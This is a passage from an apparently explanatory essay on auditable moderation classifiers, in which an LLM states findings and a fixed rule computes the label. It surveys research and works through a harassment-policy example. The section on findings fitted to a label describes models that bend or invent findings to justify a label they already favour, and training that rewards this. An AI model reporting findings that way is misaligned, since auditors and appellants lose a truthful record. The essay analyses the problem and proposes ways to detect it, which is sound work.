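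A standard three-valued logic, named after the logician Stephen Kleene, puts the values in the order no, cannot tell, yes. "And" takes the lowest of its inputs. "Not" swaps yes and no and leaves "cannot tell" alone. The harassment rule becomes

v = min(A, B, not C),

where yes means "violation", no means "no violation" and cannot tell means "human review". In code:

```
def g(A, B, C):
    if A == "no" or B == "no" or C == "yes":
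        return "no violation"
    if A == "yes" and B == "yes" and C == "no":
        return "violation"
    return "human review"
```

Three findings with three values each give 27 combinations.

| Findings | Label | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| A yes, B yes and C no | violation | 1 |
| A no, or B no, or C yes | no violation | 19 |
| All others | human review | 7 |

A post falls outside the middle row only if A is yes or cannot tell, B is yes or cannot tell, and C is no or cannot tell. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, one of which is a violation.

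The rule asks for a person only when the missing answer could matter. If the post about Dana Whitlock concerned a city councillor whom the policy counts as a public figure, A would be no and the label would be "no violation" whatever the poster meant by the quotation. A cruder rule that escalated every "cannot tell" would send 19 combinations to reviewers instead of 7. (How many posts that saves depends on how often each combination occurs.)

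Taking the minimum works well here because each finding appears in the rule only once. Suppose a policy prohibited posts where A and C hold, and also posts where B holds and C doesn't. If A and B hold and C is unknown, Kleene's logic gives "cannot tell", although the post violates the policy whether or not C holds. For rules like this, the code can try both answers to each unresolved question and escalate only if the labels differ.

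### Replaying a decision

Months later, an auditor can apply the stored version of the rule to the stored findings and compare the result with the stored label. This *replay* doesn't need the model, which the platform may have retired by then. If the labels match, the auditor has confirmed that the findings entail the label under the rule. If they differ, either the record has changed or the production code did something other than apply the rule.

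The auditor can then change one finding at a time. In Output 1, where the answer to C was wrongly "no", changing A to no, B to no, or C to yes would give "no violation". The reviewer handling the sister's appeal therefore has three answers to check against the post, and will find that C is wrong. Some labels are much less sensitive to such changes. Of the 19 combinations that give "no violation", a single change can turn 3 into "violation" and 9 others into "human review". The remaining 7 keep their label after any single change, because at least two findings independently rule out a violation.

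Kong and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded in fewer than a quarter of cases at naming an edit that reversed its own label. If a fixed rule computes the label, code can list every finding that would reverse the label if it changed, and the list is always correct under that rule. The code can't predict how the user would have to reword the post, because the model would have to read the new version and produce new findings.

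Replay also helps a policy team considering a new rule. If the questions stay the same, the team can run the new rule on old findings and count the labels that would change. A rule that adds a question requires rereading the posts.

### Hate speech as slots to fill

The method predates today's guard models. In *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022) borrowed a technique for interpreting commands. A system given "Call John" identifies an intent, making a call, and fills slots such as the contact, John. Calabrese and her colleagues treated each guideline in a hate speech policy as an intent and the conditions for violating it as slots.

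The guideline on dehumanisation has three slots: a target, a protected characteristic and a dehumanising comparison. "Immigrants are parasites" fills all three. "Artists are parasites" has a target and a comparison, but the policy doesn't protect professions, so one slot stays empty and the post is allowed. An additional slot, NegativeStance, covers authors who quote hateful speech in order to reject it. If Sᵢ is the set of slots for guideline i and N means that NegativeStance has a filler, the rule is

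violation = (all slots in S₁ filled, or all slots in S₂ filled, or …) and not N.

The model fills the slots with words from the post, so each finding comes with its own evidence. A fixed rule then determines the intent from the filled slots, so the researchers call the output an explanation of the label rather than a justification written afterwards. They also used the intents in training, by penalising combinations of slots that would lead to the wrong one. But they froze the part of the network that maps slots to intents, so the model couldn't learn to map badly filled slots to the right intent.

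They tested this on PLEAD, a dataset of 3,535 posts that people originally wrote to fool a hate speech classifier. F1 below is for classifying posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Model | F1 | Slots and words all correct |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, label only (five runs) | 79.0–80.7 | – |
| BERT, tags each word with slots | 76.8 | 0.0% |
| BART, final slot-filling model | 74.8 | 13.9% |

The final model's labels were about five points worse than RoBERTa's, so stating findings made the labels less accurate. BERT's labels were also better than the final model's, but BERT never produced a completely correct set of slots. That measure is strict, since human annotators matched each other exactly on only 21.6% of the non-hateful posts, but the final model also did much better than BERT on a more lenient measure (53.0 against 35.3). A platform that chose between these two models by label accuracy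 would therefore choose BERT, even though its findings were worse.

The exception was difficult for the model, just as distinguishing use from mention was for GPT-4. Only 40 posts in the dataset had a NegativeStance slot. People often reject hateful speech by criticising whoever said it, and the model tended to record that criticism as a derogatory opinion. If the sister had called the stranger a coward, a similar model might have listed "coward" as an insult.

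The model also sometimes filled slots with words that weren't in the post. For a post about keeping foxes away from food, it once gave the target as "apes". Code can catch this error by searching the post for the word, and the researchers suggest preventing it by restricting the model to words from the post.

### Rules with weights

A strict rule needs definite findings, so a classifier that is 51% sure of a finding has to report it as true, report it as false or answer "cannot tell". *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) instead keeps the probabilities and makes the rule flexible. It takes the probability of each category of harm from existing classifiers and combines these probabilities using weighted rules such as "self-harm implies unsafe".

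The calculation considers every *possible world* μ, which is an assignment of true (1) or false (0) to all the categories and to "unsafe". If pᵢ is the classifiers' probability for variable i and wⱼ is the weight of rule j, the score of a world is

F(μ | x) = ∏ᵢ [pᵢμᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − μᵢ)] · exp(Σⱼ wⱼ · 1[μ obeys rule j]).

The product measures how well the world fits the classifiers' probabilities, and the exponential raises the world's score for every rule the world satisfies. The probability of "unsafe" is the total score of the worlds where "unsafe" is true, divided by the total score of all worlds.

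In an example with one category, the category has probability 0.9, the direct estimate for "unsafe" is 0.3, and the rule "category implies unsafe" has weight 2. There are four worlds, since the category either applies or doesn't and the content is either safe or unsafe. Only the world where the category applies and the content is safe breaks the rule.

| Category | Unsafe | Fit | Rule factor | Score |
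|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.27 | 7.39 | 2.00 |
| true | false | 0.63 | 1 | 0.63 |
| false | true | 0.03 | 7.39 | 0.22 |
| false | false | 0.07 | 7.39 | 0.52 |

The probability of "unsafe" is 2.22 / 3.36, or about 0.66. The rule has more than doubled the direct estimate, but the label remains uncertain. Even if the category were certain, the probability would be only 0.76. The calculation becomes strict entailment only when the finding is certain and the weight is infinite.

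An auditor can still replay this calculation exactly, so a deterministic computation doesn't have to be a logical one. The direct estimate of 0.3 comes from the text itself, so the content can influence the label without passing through any category. Kang and Li's rules lead from a category to "unsafe" or to another category. An exception like C would need a rule that leads away from "unsafe".

R²-Guard's weighted rules improved detection. Its average AUPRC over six benchmarks, a measure of how well it ranks unsafe text above safe text, was 0.869, compared with 0.816 for taking the highest probability from the same underlying classifiers. That improvement may matter more than strict entailment to a platform that mainly wants good rankings, but a weighted sum over possible worlds is less useful to a user who receives a statement of reasons.

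### Policies written as formulas and programs

More recent systems give the questions to LLMs and keep the rule strict. Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, present Logitext, a language for marking up a policy so that its clauses stay in ordinary English and a formula connects them. One of their policies prohibits disruptive messages, with the rule

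d = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ (C₃ ∨ C₄ ∨ C₅).

The message must address a group (C₁), the group must be defined by a characteristic such as ethnicity or gender (C₂), and the message must involve bias, violence or genocide (C₃ to C₅). An LLM judges each clause, and Z3, a widely used logic solver, evaluates the formula.

Oh and colleagues tested how much the formula helps by asking models for both the clause values and the overall label, then comparing each model's label with the one the formula gave for the same clause values. On five moderation policies, smaller models were considerably less accurate when they combined the clauses themselves. The loss was smaller for stronger models and larger for policies with more clauses. A strong model applying a three-part harassment policy may therefore gain little accuracy from a fixed rule, but the rule still guarantees the auditor that the label follows from the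 clause values, which a model's own label only tends to do.

The full Logitext system has mixed classification results. With GPT-4o, it labelled content more accurately than ordinary prompting on the moderation policies, but the test used only about a dozen messages per policy. In a larger rerun on ten other tasks, it beat prompting with examples on seven. One of its losses was on detecting abuse in context (0.63 against 0.75, on 50 items). The researchers attribute such losses mainly to wrong answers about individual clauses.

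Logitext can also choose a combination of clause values and have the LLM write a message that fits it. An auditor could use this to get a test post for each of the 27 combinations in the harassment policy. When asked to list the combinations by itself, GPT-5 missed more than 99% of those that Z3 found for the moderation policies.

*To Jev or Not?* (2026) studies the same approach for hate speech. It compares models that classify a text directly with models that answer questions about the target and the abuse, whose answers a rule then combines. *Case as Judge* (2026) instead uses findings to look up similar past cases. Its extractor, trained on 100,000 annotated posts, turns a post into structured attributes with the words that support them. The system can keep the same extractor when the policy changes, but it has no rule for computing the label from the findings, so an auditor can't recompute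 the label from them alone.

Some policies need more than a formula. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) compiles a policy into a Python program that determines which questions to ask, which part of the text to show the model, and how to combine the answers. The program can also use *extractors*, pieces of code that pull exact information from the text, much like the fourth finding suggested above. One policy in the paper requires a customer service agent to pass a conversation to a person once the user has raised the same unresolved problem three times. A small model can judge whether two messages raise the same problem, and code can count how many times the user has raised it.

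The small model receives only the question and the relevant text, never the policy. The system logs every question, the text it applied to and the answer. When the program gets a training example wrong, another LLM replays the code on the logged answers to find which ones would have had to differ for the result to be correct, then looks for the fault in the questions or the code.

Mazza and Levi, of the company Plurai, tested SCOPE on four policies for AI agents and assistants, not on user posts. When GPT-5.4 Nano answered SCOPE's questions instead of applying the whole policy directly, accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.82 on the customer service policy and from 0.59 to 0.87 on a policy for checking research plans.

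The predictions were also more stable. On a task with several possible labels per item, two open models running the compiled program changed their answers on 5–7% of items over five runs, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, applying the policy directly, changed theirs on 37% and 26%. Some of the stability may have come from turning reasoning off, which was done only for the open models.

Mazza and Levi have LLMs write and revise the program, and the search keeps the most accurate version. For one combination of task and model, that version contained a single question, which was the policy itself. Accuracy rose from 0.87 to 0.93, but the only finding left was the label. A platform that wants findings for appeals and audits has to require them, because a search for accuracy may remove them.

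### Meta's classifier for internal data

In June 2026, Meta described a related system that labels its internal data for privacy controls. A field called "age" might hold a person's age, which needs protection, or the number of seconds before a temporary file expires, which doesn't. The classifier returns a category along with a confidence score, a trace of the evidence, the rule that matched, and the versions of the context, rules and prompt. In one review, engineers used such a record to reconstruct why an item had received its label, without running the LLM again.

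The matched rule reads signals about the data directly, such as where a field came from and which team owns it, rather than findings stated by an LLM, so it belongs with the hard rules described earlier. These rules settle about 85% of cases in milliseconds. An LLM labels the remaining 15%, using roughly 400 times as much compute, and explains its own decision. Both methods return output in the same format, so an auditor has to check the matched-rule field to know whether the trace is a derivation or a self-report.

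LLMs help write new rules by exposing stable patterns in past decisions. Each candidate rule must pass tests on reviewed examples and then run on live traffic without affecting any labels. A person must approve any rule that could change how Meta protects sensitive data. The system also tests for fragile decisions by hiding one signal at a time and classifying the item again. If hiding a single weak signal changes the label, a person reviews the decision.

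A content platform could copy the record format, the staged testing and the review of fragile decisions. The direct rules would transfer less well because they use facts already stored in a database, such as a field's origin and owner. A platform has no such record of why someone quoted a threat.

### What VERDICT proves

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents and evaluates VERDICT, a system that decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials and provides an explicit proof for its decisions. The task is similar to moderation because both involve judging a text against written criteria and assigning a label.

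LLMs translate the trial's criteria into a formula φ over individual conditions, such as a diagnosis or a test result, and search the patient's record for the value of each one. VERDICT marks a value as *observed* if the record contains it, *imputed* if an explicit policy on missing data supplies it, and *unresolved* otherwise. A solver then finds the patient eligible exactly when some assignment of the unresolved values makes φ true together with S, the set of observed and imputed values.

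This method treats uncertainty differently from the three-valued rule. Suppose φ stated the conditions for "violation" and the model couldn't tell whether C held. The solver could satisfy φ by assuming that C is no, so the label would be "violation", with that assumption on record. Leaning towards eligibility makes sense for a trial, where clinicians still make the final decision. A platform that copied the method without reversing the question would remove posts based on an assumption.

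To explain an ineligible result, a second solver keeps φ fixed and finds the fewest values in S that must change to make φ true, called the *pivotal conditions*. For the reporting post, it would return C. For an eligible patient, the solver finds the fewest changes that would make φ false. The abusive post is the equivalent case, and changing any one of A, B or C would be enough. A solver that returns a single smallest answer would return only one of these, so a platform should list all three for the user.

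The researchers prove that, if the solvers work correctly, VERDICT's decision, derivation, assumptions and pivotal conditions are correct relative to the formal representation. Changing the pivotal conditions in that representation therefore reverses the decision 100% of the time. For comparison, the researchers tested matchers that use only an LLM by rewriting patient records to remove each matcher's stated reasons for rejection. The decisions changed in 26.6% to 65.0% of the cases that a checking model accepted as valid. These rates aren't directly comparable with VERDICT's 100%, which comes from changing formal values rather than text. A clinician who checked some of the rewritten records also judged only about 80% of them valid.

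A different experiment gives better evidence for moving the rule into code. The researchers gave GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini the verified conditions and values for each case, with missing values already filled in under the policy, so the models just had to draw the conclusion. Depending on the model and prompt, they reached the decision the policy required in only 71.4% to 81.1% of cases. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better, but a fixed rule eliminates this kind of failure.

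The proof doesn't cover how the LLM interprets the original text. The researchers state that an LLM may mistranslate the criteria, miss a fact in the record or misapply a policy on missing data, and that the solver would then reach a wrong decision through valid logic. With GPT-5-mini, VERDICT's decisions differed from the reference labels in 59 of 363 cases. In 31 of them, it had filled in missing information differently from what the labels implied, and in 10 it had misread the text. In another 14, the reference labels used a looser standard than strict eligibility. None of the causes the researchers list was an error in the solver's logic.

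The same limit applies to a content classifier, because its rule also starts from values that a model has written. Output 1 would pass every formal check, even though the post asks people to report the account. A replay gives "violation" again, and changing the stored value of C to yes reverses the label. The proof also would not cover what happens when a tester edits the post itself, because the rule can respond only if the edit changes the values the model writes.

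A moderation finding can also be harder to check than a medical one. A patient's record may state the stage of a cancer or the result of a kidney test, but whether a post demeans someone depends on its context and on how the platform reads its own policy. The solver can check whether the label follows from the findings, but the "safety compiler" that Liu and colleagues found missing would have to check whether the findings are true of the post.

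## Errors that a fixed rule leaves in place

Besides false findings, which are the gap in VERDICT's proof, other errors also survive a fixed rule. The rule itself can misstate the policy, the post may not contain enough evidence for an answer, or the model may choose its findings to produce a label it already favours. A replay of the stored record would pass in all of these cases.

### How small error rates combine

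Suppose a classifier answers each of the three harassment questions correctly 95% of the time on every kind of post, and its errors are independent. An abusive post gets the label "violation" only if the answers are yes, yes and no, so all three have to be right:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857.

The classifier catches 85.7% of true violations and misses about one in seven. For a post that quotes abuse in order to report it, all three answers should be yes. The rule wrongly gives "violation" when the model gets A and B right and C wrong:

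0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.045.

Reporting posts get the wrong label 4.5% of the time and the right label 95.5% of the time, but the model answers all three questions correctly on only 85.7% of reporting posts. So for nearly one reporting post in ten, the label is right but the record contains a false finding.

Violations become harder to catch as a policy adds conditions that must all hold. With ten conditions, the same model would catch only 60% of violations. To catch 95% with three conditions, it would have to answer each question correctly 98.3% of the time.

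Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same model reads the same post each time. Sarcasm, for example, might mislead it about both the target and the tone. The last column below gives the lowest and highest possible rates if each answer is still right 95% of the time.

| Outcome | Correct A, B, C | Independent errors | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| True violation caught | yes, yes, no | 85.7% | 85–95% |
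| Reporting post wrongly flagged | yes, yes, yes | 4.5% | 0–5% |
| Harmless post wrongly flagged | no, no, no | 0.24% | 0–5% |

If all the errors fall on the same posts, the classifier catches more violations, because it gets everything right on the rest. But when errors coincide, the rule can also flag many more harmless posts. It flags a harmless post only if the model is wrong about both A and B, which happens with about 1 post in 420 when errors are independent. If the model always makes those two mistakes together and still gets C right, the rule flags 1 harmless post in 20. Since most posts on a platform are harmless, these flags could account for most of the wrong removals.

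The assumption that accuracy is the same on every kind of post also matters. Suppose 2% of posts quote abuse to report it, and the model always answers no to C. Its answers to C are right 98% of the time, but it flags every reporting post on which it gets A and B right. A platform therefore needs to measure accuracy on C separately for posts that quote abuse. Asking each question three times and taking the majority would cut a 5% error rate to 0.7% if the errors were independent, but it wouldn't help if the model misread the post the same way each time.

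### Which errors a hand-written rule removes

An accuracy of 95% may be optimistic. *RuleSafe-VL*, the moderation benchmark from May 2026, tests the steps of a decision separately. It divides public policies from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 atomic rules, the smallest conditions that can be checked independently, with 92 relations between them. Its 2,166 cases each combine an image with some text and concern nudity, dangerous behaviour or graphic injury.

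Ten models attempted four tasks, and two trained experts did the same tasks on 450 of the cases. The scores are macro-F1, which averages F1 across the possible answers.

| Task | Best model | Experts | Errors under a hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which atomic rules apply to a case | 69.3 | 91.2 | remain |
| Say how the atomic rules relate | 64.8 | 86.7 | removed, if the rule is right |
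| Say whether there is enough evidence to decide | 64.5 | 88.9 | partly removed |
| Decide, once given the missing context | 67.1 | 91.5 | partly removed |

(The last column is an inference from the tasks. The researchers didn't test a fixed rule.)

A hand-written rule doesn't help with the first task, since the model still has to identify which conditions the post meets. It does remove the second task from individual decisions, because a person works out once that C cancels the prohibition. For the third, code can determine whether a missing answer matters, but the model has to detect that the answer is missing.

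On the fourth task, the rule might help considerably. The researchers told the models the audience and purpose of each post, but the models often still failed to apply the exception. GPT-5.4 was right 69.3% of the time when the post had no special purpose and 49.7% when its purpose was public safety. InternVL3.5-8B, an open model, correctly labelled 99.5% of the versions that broke the policy and 22.4% of those that complied. The best model labelled every version correctly in 35.4% of cases, compared with 84.2% for the experts. A fixed rule would apply the exception whenever a finding stated the purpose. On a real platform, though, the model usually has to infer the purpose from the post.

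Models are worst at inferring purpose, which is the subject of finding C. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the first task, scored 82.8 on conditions about visible content and 67.4 on conditions about purpose. LLaVAGuard-7B, a model trained for safety classification, scored 83.7 and 35.9. The benchmark's policies contain 31 relations in which one condition overrides another, and in 30 of them a purpose condition overrides a content condition. Models therefore make the most errors on the findings that most often reverse a label.

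The gap between models and experts may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because under the first task's prompt a rule applies if the content is relevant to its conditions, while the annotators required evidence that the content met those conditions. The labels may also slightly favour some models, because GPT-5.5 and a Claude 4.6 model supplied provisional labels. Experts settled every disagreement but audited only 300 of the unanimous cases.

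### Checking quotations against the post

One remedy for false findings is a quotation check, in which code searches the post for the words the model quoted as evidence. This catches invented evidence with little compute and without relying on another model's judgment.

However, the search only confirms that the quoted words appear in the text. An abuser could insult Dana Whitlock and add, "Please report the account of anyone who defends her." A model could copy "Please report the account" as evidence for C, and the check would pass. The rule would then leave the abuse up, even though the quoted words don't support C in context.

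A false "no" is harder to catch, because the model has no supporting words to copy. The model made this mistake in Output 1, where it missed that the sister was reporting the abuse. Code can still look for signs that a "no" needs review. One sign is that C is "no" but the words supporting B are in quotation marks, as "worthless thief" and "make her sorry" are in the reporting post. This check would send Output 1 to a reviewer, but it would miss people who repeat abuse without quotation marks and would send some abusers' posts to reviewers unnecessarily.

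### Correct verdicts with false findings

Software can check findings more thoroughly when they concern computer code. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) audited LLMs that look for security flaws in programs, such as "use after free", in which a program uses memory it has already released. Each model filled in a structured record listing the variables and operations involved, how each operation changes the state of the memory, which flaws are present, and a final verdict. The paper's system, VERA, then checked whether the record matched the code and was consistent with itself.

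Six models were tested on 851 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a patched one. The table shows how often records failed five of the checks.

| What the check looks for | Fails when verdict is correct | Fails when verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or invented variables and operations | 51% | 48% |
| References to undeclared paths through the code | 23% | 22% |
| Steps left out of the trace | 31% | 31% |
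| Wrong changes of state | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict or claims that don't match the rest of the record | 64% | 59% |

The findings behind correct verdicts were no better than those behind wrong ones. A fixed rule that computed the verdict from the claims could remove some of the failures in the last row, but it would leave those in the other four, where the record misdescribes the code or omits part of it.

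These figures may overstate the problem for a more accurate classifier. In a smaller manual audit, Hu and colleagues found that four models gave correct verdicts only 46–60% of the time on a set in which half the functions were vulnerable. Guessing would be right about half the time on that set, so many of the correct verdicts are luck, and there is little reason to expect better reasoning behind them than behind the incorrect ones. A classifier that was right 95% of the time might show a clearer difference.

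The paper's abstract says that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the published breakdown of the manual audit doesn't yield that number. Another headline figure, that VERA exposes 87% of the errors an LLM judge misses, assumes that VERA's own flags are correct.

The researchers tested the checks by inserting known errors into records. VERA found every verdict that contradicted the record's claims, and 53–68% of the missing or invented variables and operations. It relies on an LLM judge to find unsupported assumptions, and the results depended heavily on which model was the judge. GPT-4.1 caught 20–47%, depending on the type of flaw, while Mistral Large caught 90–100%. Most checks on a moderation finding would also rely on an LLM judge, because software can't list every insult in a post the way it can list every operation in a function.

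Using a different model as the checker doesn't ensure independent errors either. Of the 1,468 functions that all six models assessed, all six wrongly flagged the same 103 safe ones. If half of the functions were safe, models with independent errors would each have to flag about 72% of the safe ones to agree this often. It seems more likely that the same features of the code misled all six.

### When the rule misstates the policy

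If the engineers forget the exception and write "violation if A and B", the rule will label the reporting post a violation even though both findings are correct. Rerunning the rule on the recorded findings will give the same verdict, and no check of the findings will reveal the mistake.

The harassment rule used so far has a less obvious fault, which shows in this post: "A stranger wrote 'Dana Whitlock is a worthless thief.' Please report him. He's Karl Benning from Elm Road, and someone should break his windows." The answers to A, B and C are all yes, so the exception for quoted words also excuses the poster's own threat against Benning, and the label is "no violation". The repair is to have the model answer the three questions separately for each target and have the code flag the post if any target meets A and B but not C. All three answers are yes for Whitlock, but Benning meets only A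 and B, so the label becomes "violation".

A policy team can review the label for each of the 27 combinations of findings, which would expose a slip such as writing "or" for "and". This review wouldn't expose the fault above, because "no violation" is the correct label for yes, yes, yes on the original reporting post. It also wouldn't reveal a missing exception, because none of the combinations includes it. To find these errors, the team has to sample real posts, including ones the classifier left up, and look for cases where reviewers accept every finding but reject the label.

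Careful people can also read the same policy differently. Two trained experts independently classified the relations in *RuleSafe-VL* and reached an agreement score of 0.76 before a third expert settled the differences. They most often disagreed about whether a condition cancels another rule, shifts its threshold or determines whether it applies. In the harassment policy, quoting abuse to report it might cancel the prohibition altogether, or excuse insults but not threats. The code must implement one reading, even if the people who wrote the policy never chose one.

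A platform could have an LLM translate the policy into a rule, but that would bring back the errors from the benchmark's second task. Those errors would at least be in one short piece of code that people can inspect before it affects any posts.

### Evidence too thin to decide

The three-valued rule sends a post to a person when a missing answer could change the label, but only if the model answers "cannot tell". The third task in *RuleSafe-VL* suggests that many models won't. The table shows how often four models correctly recognised cases with and without enough evidence for a decision, given as ranges across the three policy areas.

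| Model | Enough evidence | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78–83% | 14–34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90–92% | 4–13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76–79% | 33–54% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 17–47% | 88–94% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini usually treated cases as decidable when important context was missing. Claude did so less often. InternVL tended to make the opposite error, marking decidable cases "underdetermined", which on a platform would fill the review queue with posts that didn't need human review. The prompt may have contributed to the errors by GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude, since it instructs models not to choose "underdetermined" just because some information could be missing.

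The benchmark's researchers also base their claim that strong models may force decisions on a different comparison, which doesn't support it. They grouped cases by whether the text, the image and the two together each gave enough evidence. Where none of the three did, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 10.6% and Claude's was 7.4%. But a model that forced decisions should do very well where all three gave enough evidence, and there the two models scored only 16.2% and 8.2%. The researchers give no definition of accuracy with these figures, though perhaps they counted a case as correct only if the model judged all three versions correctly. Whatever the definition, low scores on both groups don't show a bias towards deciding.

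Explaining the policy's structure didn't solve the problem. When the researchers added the atomic rules and their relations to the prompt, changes in macro-F1 on the third task ranged from −3.8 points (GPT-5.4) to +5.5 (InternVL). When they instead told models to consider whether the policy had several conditions and how these interact, the changes ranged from −4.4 (Claude) to +2.2 (Gemini). The second result is weak evidence about the value of reasoning, because the printed prompt asks for the label before a short rationale. Neither version allows the model to answer "cannot tell" for each condition separately, which might be easier than judging the whole case.

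Hu and colleagues had six models judge whether functions failed to release a resource, such as an open file, even when the answer could depend on code the models couldn't see. The models flagged 75% of the functions that had this flaw and 73% of those that didn't, so their verdicts carried almost no information. Some records cited operations that appeared nowhere in the code.

A human reviewer who is sent only "Look at this" and a quoted insult can't tell what the poster meant either. The platform may need to supply the rest of the thread or ask the poster what they meant, and the policy needs a default decision for posts whose meaning is still unclear.

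### Findings fitted to a label

Suppose the model reads the reporting post and, because of the threat, leans towards "violation" before it writes anything, as the probes described earlier suggest a model can. Only one set of answers leads to that label, and if the prompt contains the rule, the model can work out which. It correctly writes yes for A and B but incorrectly writes no for C, and the code computes "violation". Changing C in the record would still reverse the label, but the model's early leaning towards "violation" produced the finding on C.

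A model that leans towards "no violation" has more options, since it can answer no to A, no to B or yes to C, whichever is easiest to defend. The model need not intend to deceive, because answers that fit the expected label may simply be the most probable text. Training can strengthen this habit. If developers reward the model whenever the rule's output matches the correct label, all seven yes/no combinations that give "no violation" earn the same reward, although only one describes the post accurately.

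Hu and colleagues believe the models in their experiment flagged safe code because it resembled vulnerable code, and then invented evidence for the verdict. In 32.3% of pairs, a model made the same errors on the vulnerable and patched versions. That fits their explanation, but the two versions share most of their code, so a model that reached its verdict by misreading that code would also repeat its errors.

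#### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studies image classifiers made of neural networks with two parts. The first part predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as whether a knee x-ray shows bone spurs. The second predicts the label, such as the severity of arthritis, from those concepts alone. A radiologist can correct a concept and see the predicted severity change, much as an appeals reviewer can change C.

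The two parts can learn separately, with the second using the true concepts, or jointly. When the networks identified bird species from 112 attributes, joint training gave an error rate of 19.9%, separate training gave 24.0%, and an ordinary network without concepts gave 17.5%. Koh and colleagues note that joint training lets the model adjust its concepts to predict the label more accurately. However, a "wing colour" value that has shifted to help identify the species no longer describes only the wing.

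A concept's value can carry information beyond the concept itself, which researchers call *leakage*. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raised the problem early on. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues then showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that leakage can occur even when the network that predicts the concepts and the network that uses them are trained separately. They trained one network to recognise two concepts in images of handwritten digits, "is a four" and "is a five", and removed every four and five from the data. A second network used the two predicted probabilities to classify each digit as odd or even. The concepts were useless for this task, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The predicted probability that a digit is a four depends on how much it resembles one,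 and the second network had learned to use those resemblances.

A hand-written rule can't learn to decode hidden information like this, and yes/no answers carry less of it than probabilities do. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) links leakage to such soft values, although *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports a weaker form with binary concepts too. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that reduce their concepts to binary values before predicting the label. Three yes/no findings can still easily encode a label with two values. The danger with a fixed rule is that the model learns, from the prompt or from training, which answers produce a given label.

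Mahinpei and colleagues also found that leakage gets worse when a concept is missing. In an artificial task that depended on three independent concepts, they gave a jointly trained model only two. It still predicted the label with an AUC of 0.999, while a network that used the true values of those two concepts reached 0.875. The jointly trained model's values for the two concepts also carried information about the third.

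A missing exception could have the same effect in moderation. Suppose the harassment policy allows people to insult themselves, but the rule omits that exception. Dana posts, "Dana Whitlock here. I ate the last éclair, so I'm a worthless thief." The accurate answers to the rule's questions are yes, yes and no, which lead the rule to remove her joke. A model that wrongly answers no to question A produces the right label from a false finding.

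Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage of this kind is benign. Concept sets are nearly always incomplete in practice, and forbidding leakage then reduces accuracy. He proposes training that also minimises errors when someone has set all the concepts to their true values, so that a leaky model remains accurate and still responds properly to corrections. That is a good defence when users want accurate labels and the ability to correct them, but the findings in an audit record must themselves be true. If Dana's post is recorded as not targeting an identifiable person when it does, that finding is false even if the label is sensible.

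Such a finding can still alert the policy team to a gap in the rule. The team could add a question such as "Does any other exception apply, and which?" and send every case that gets a yes to a reviewer. The model could then explicitly record what the other questions leave out, though it may not always do so. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave their model a spare unit for the missing concept, the unit didn't reliably learn the concept, and leakage continued.

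Researchers measure leakage by comparing how much information the predicted concepts give about the label with how much the true concepts give. An auditor could do the same with a sample of posts for which people have answered A, B and C. If the model's answers to C track the correct labels more closely than the human answers do, the model may be adjusting C to fit the label. A low leakage score doesn't prove that the findings are good. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a model called ECBM had almost no leakage because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts. The classifier behind Output 3, which decides by the word "worthless", could score low for the same reason. A fixed rule prevents this bypass, but the model can then reach a favoured label only by changing its findings.

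#### Separate calls and hidden rules

Separate calls, as in SCOPE, keep the model from seeing its other answers. But each call still reads the post, so the same early impression of the post can affect every answer.

Separate calls can also introduce errors. One example is the post "Dana Whitlock at the Mill Road bakery makes lovely bread. The mayor is a worthless thief." A call about A finds a private person, Dana, and a separate call about B finds an insult, which is aimed at the mayor. If C is no, the rule gives "violation", although the post doesn't insult Dana. To prevent this, the call about B has to name the target found in A, so the calls can't be entirely separate.

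Leaving the rule out of the prompts helps less if the questions reveal it. A question about quoting abuse "in order to report or condemn it" obviously describes an exception, and a model trained on the platform's labels may have learned the rule anyway. More neutral questions, such as "Who wrote the insulting words?" and "What does the poster ask readers to do?", would reveal less, and code could then derive C from the answers.

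#### Changing the rule

A more direct test changes the rule in the prompt and keeps the post and questions fixed. The findings describe the post, so they shouldn't change. For the reporting post, a tester could replace "violation if A and B and not C" with "violation if A and B and C". A classifier that reads the post accurately answers yes to C both times, and only the computed label changes. A classifier that fits its findings to a "violation" label answers no to C under the original rule and yes under the new one.

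Answers also vary between identical runs, so the tester should repeat each version and compare

P(C = yes | post, original rule) with P(C = yes | post, changed rule).

A difference well beyond the usual variation would be good evidence that the model fits its findings to a label. None of the moderation studies described so far reports this test. The closest is the codebook experiment that removed an exception from the instructions, but it measured only whether the labels changed, not whether the findings did.

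If the new rule deletes C, a model might stop counting quoted insults under B, which would be a reasonable new reading of the policy. Reversing the exception could also confuse a model that has learned that harassment policies protect people who report abuse. A smaller change keeps the conditions and alters only the consequence, for example from removing the post to adding a warning.

The test also can't detect a rule that the model has absorbed in training and applies regardless of the prompt. Stable findings may also be false. A model that answers no to C for every post, under every rule, would pass the test.

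## How the three designs compare

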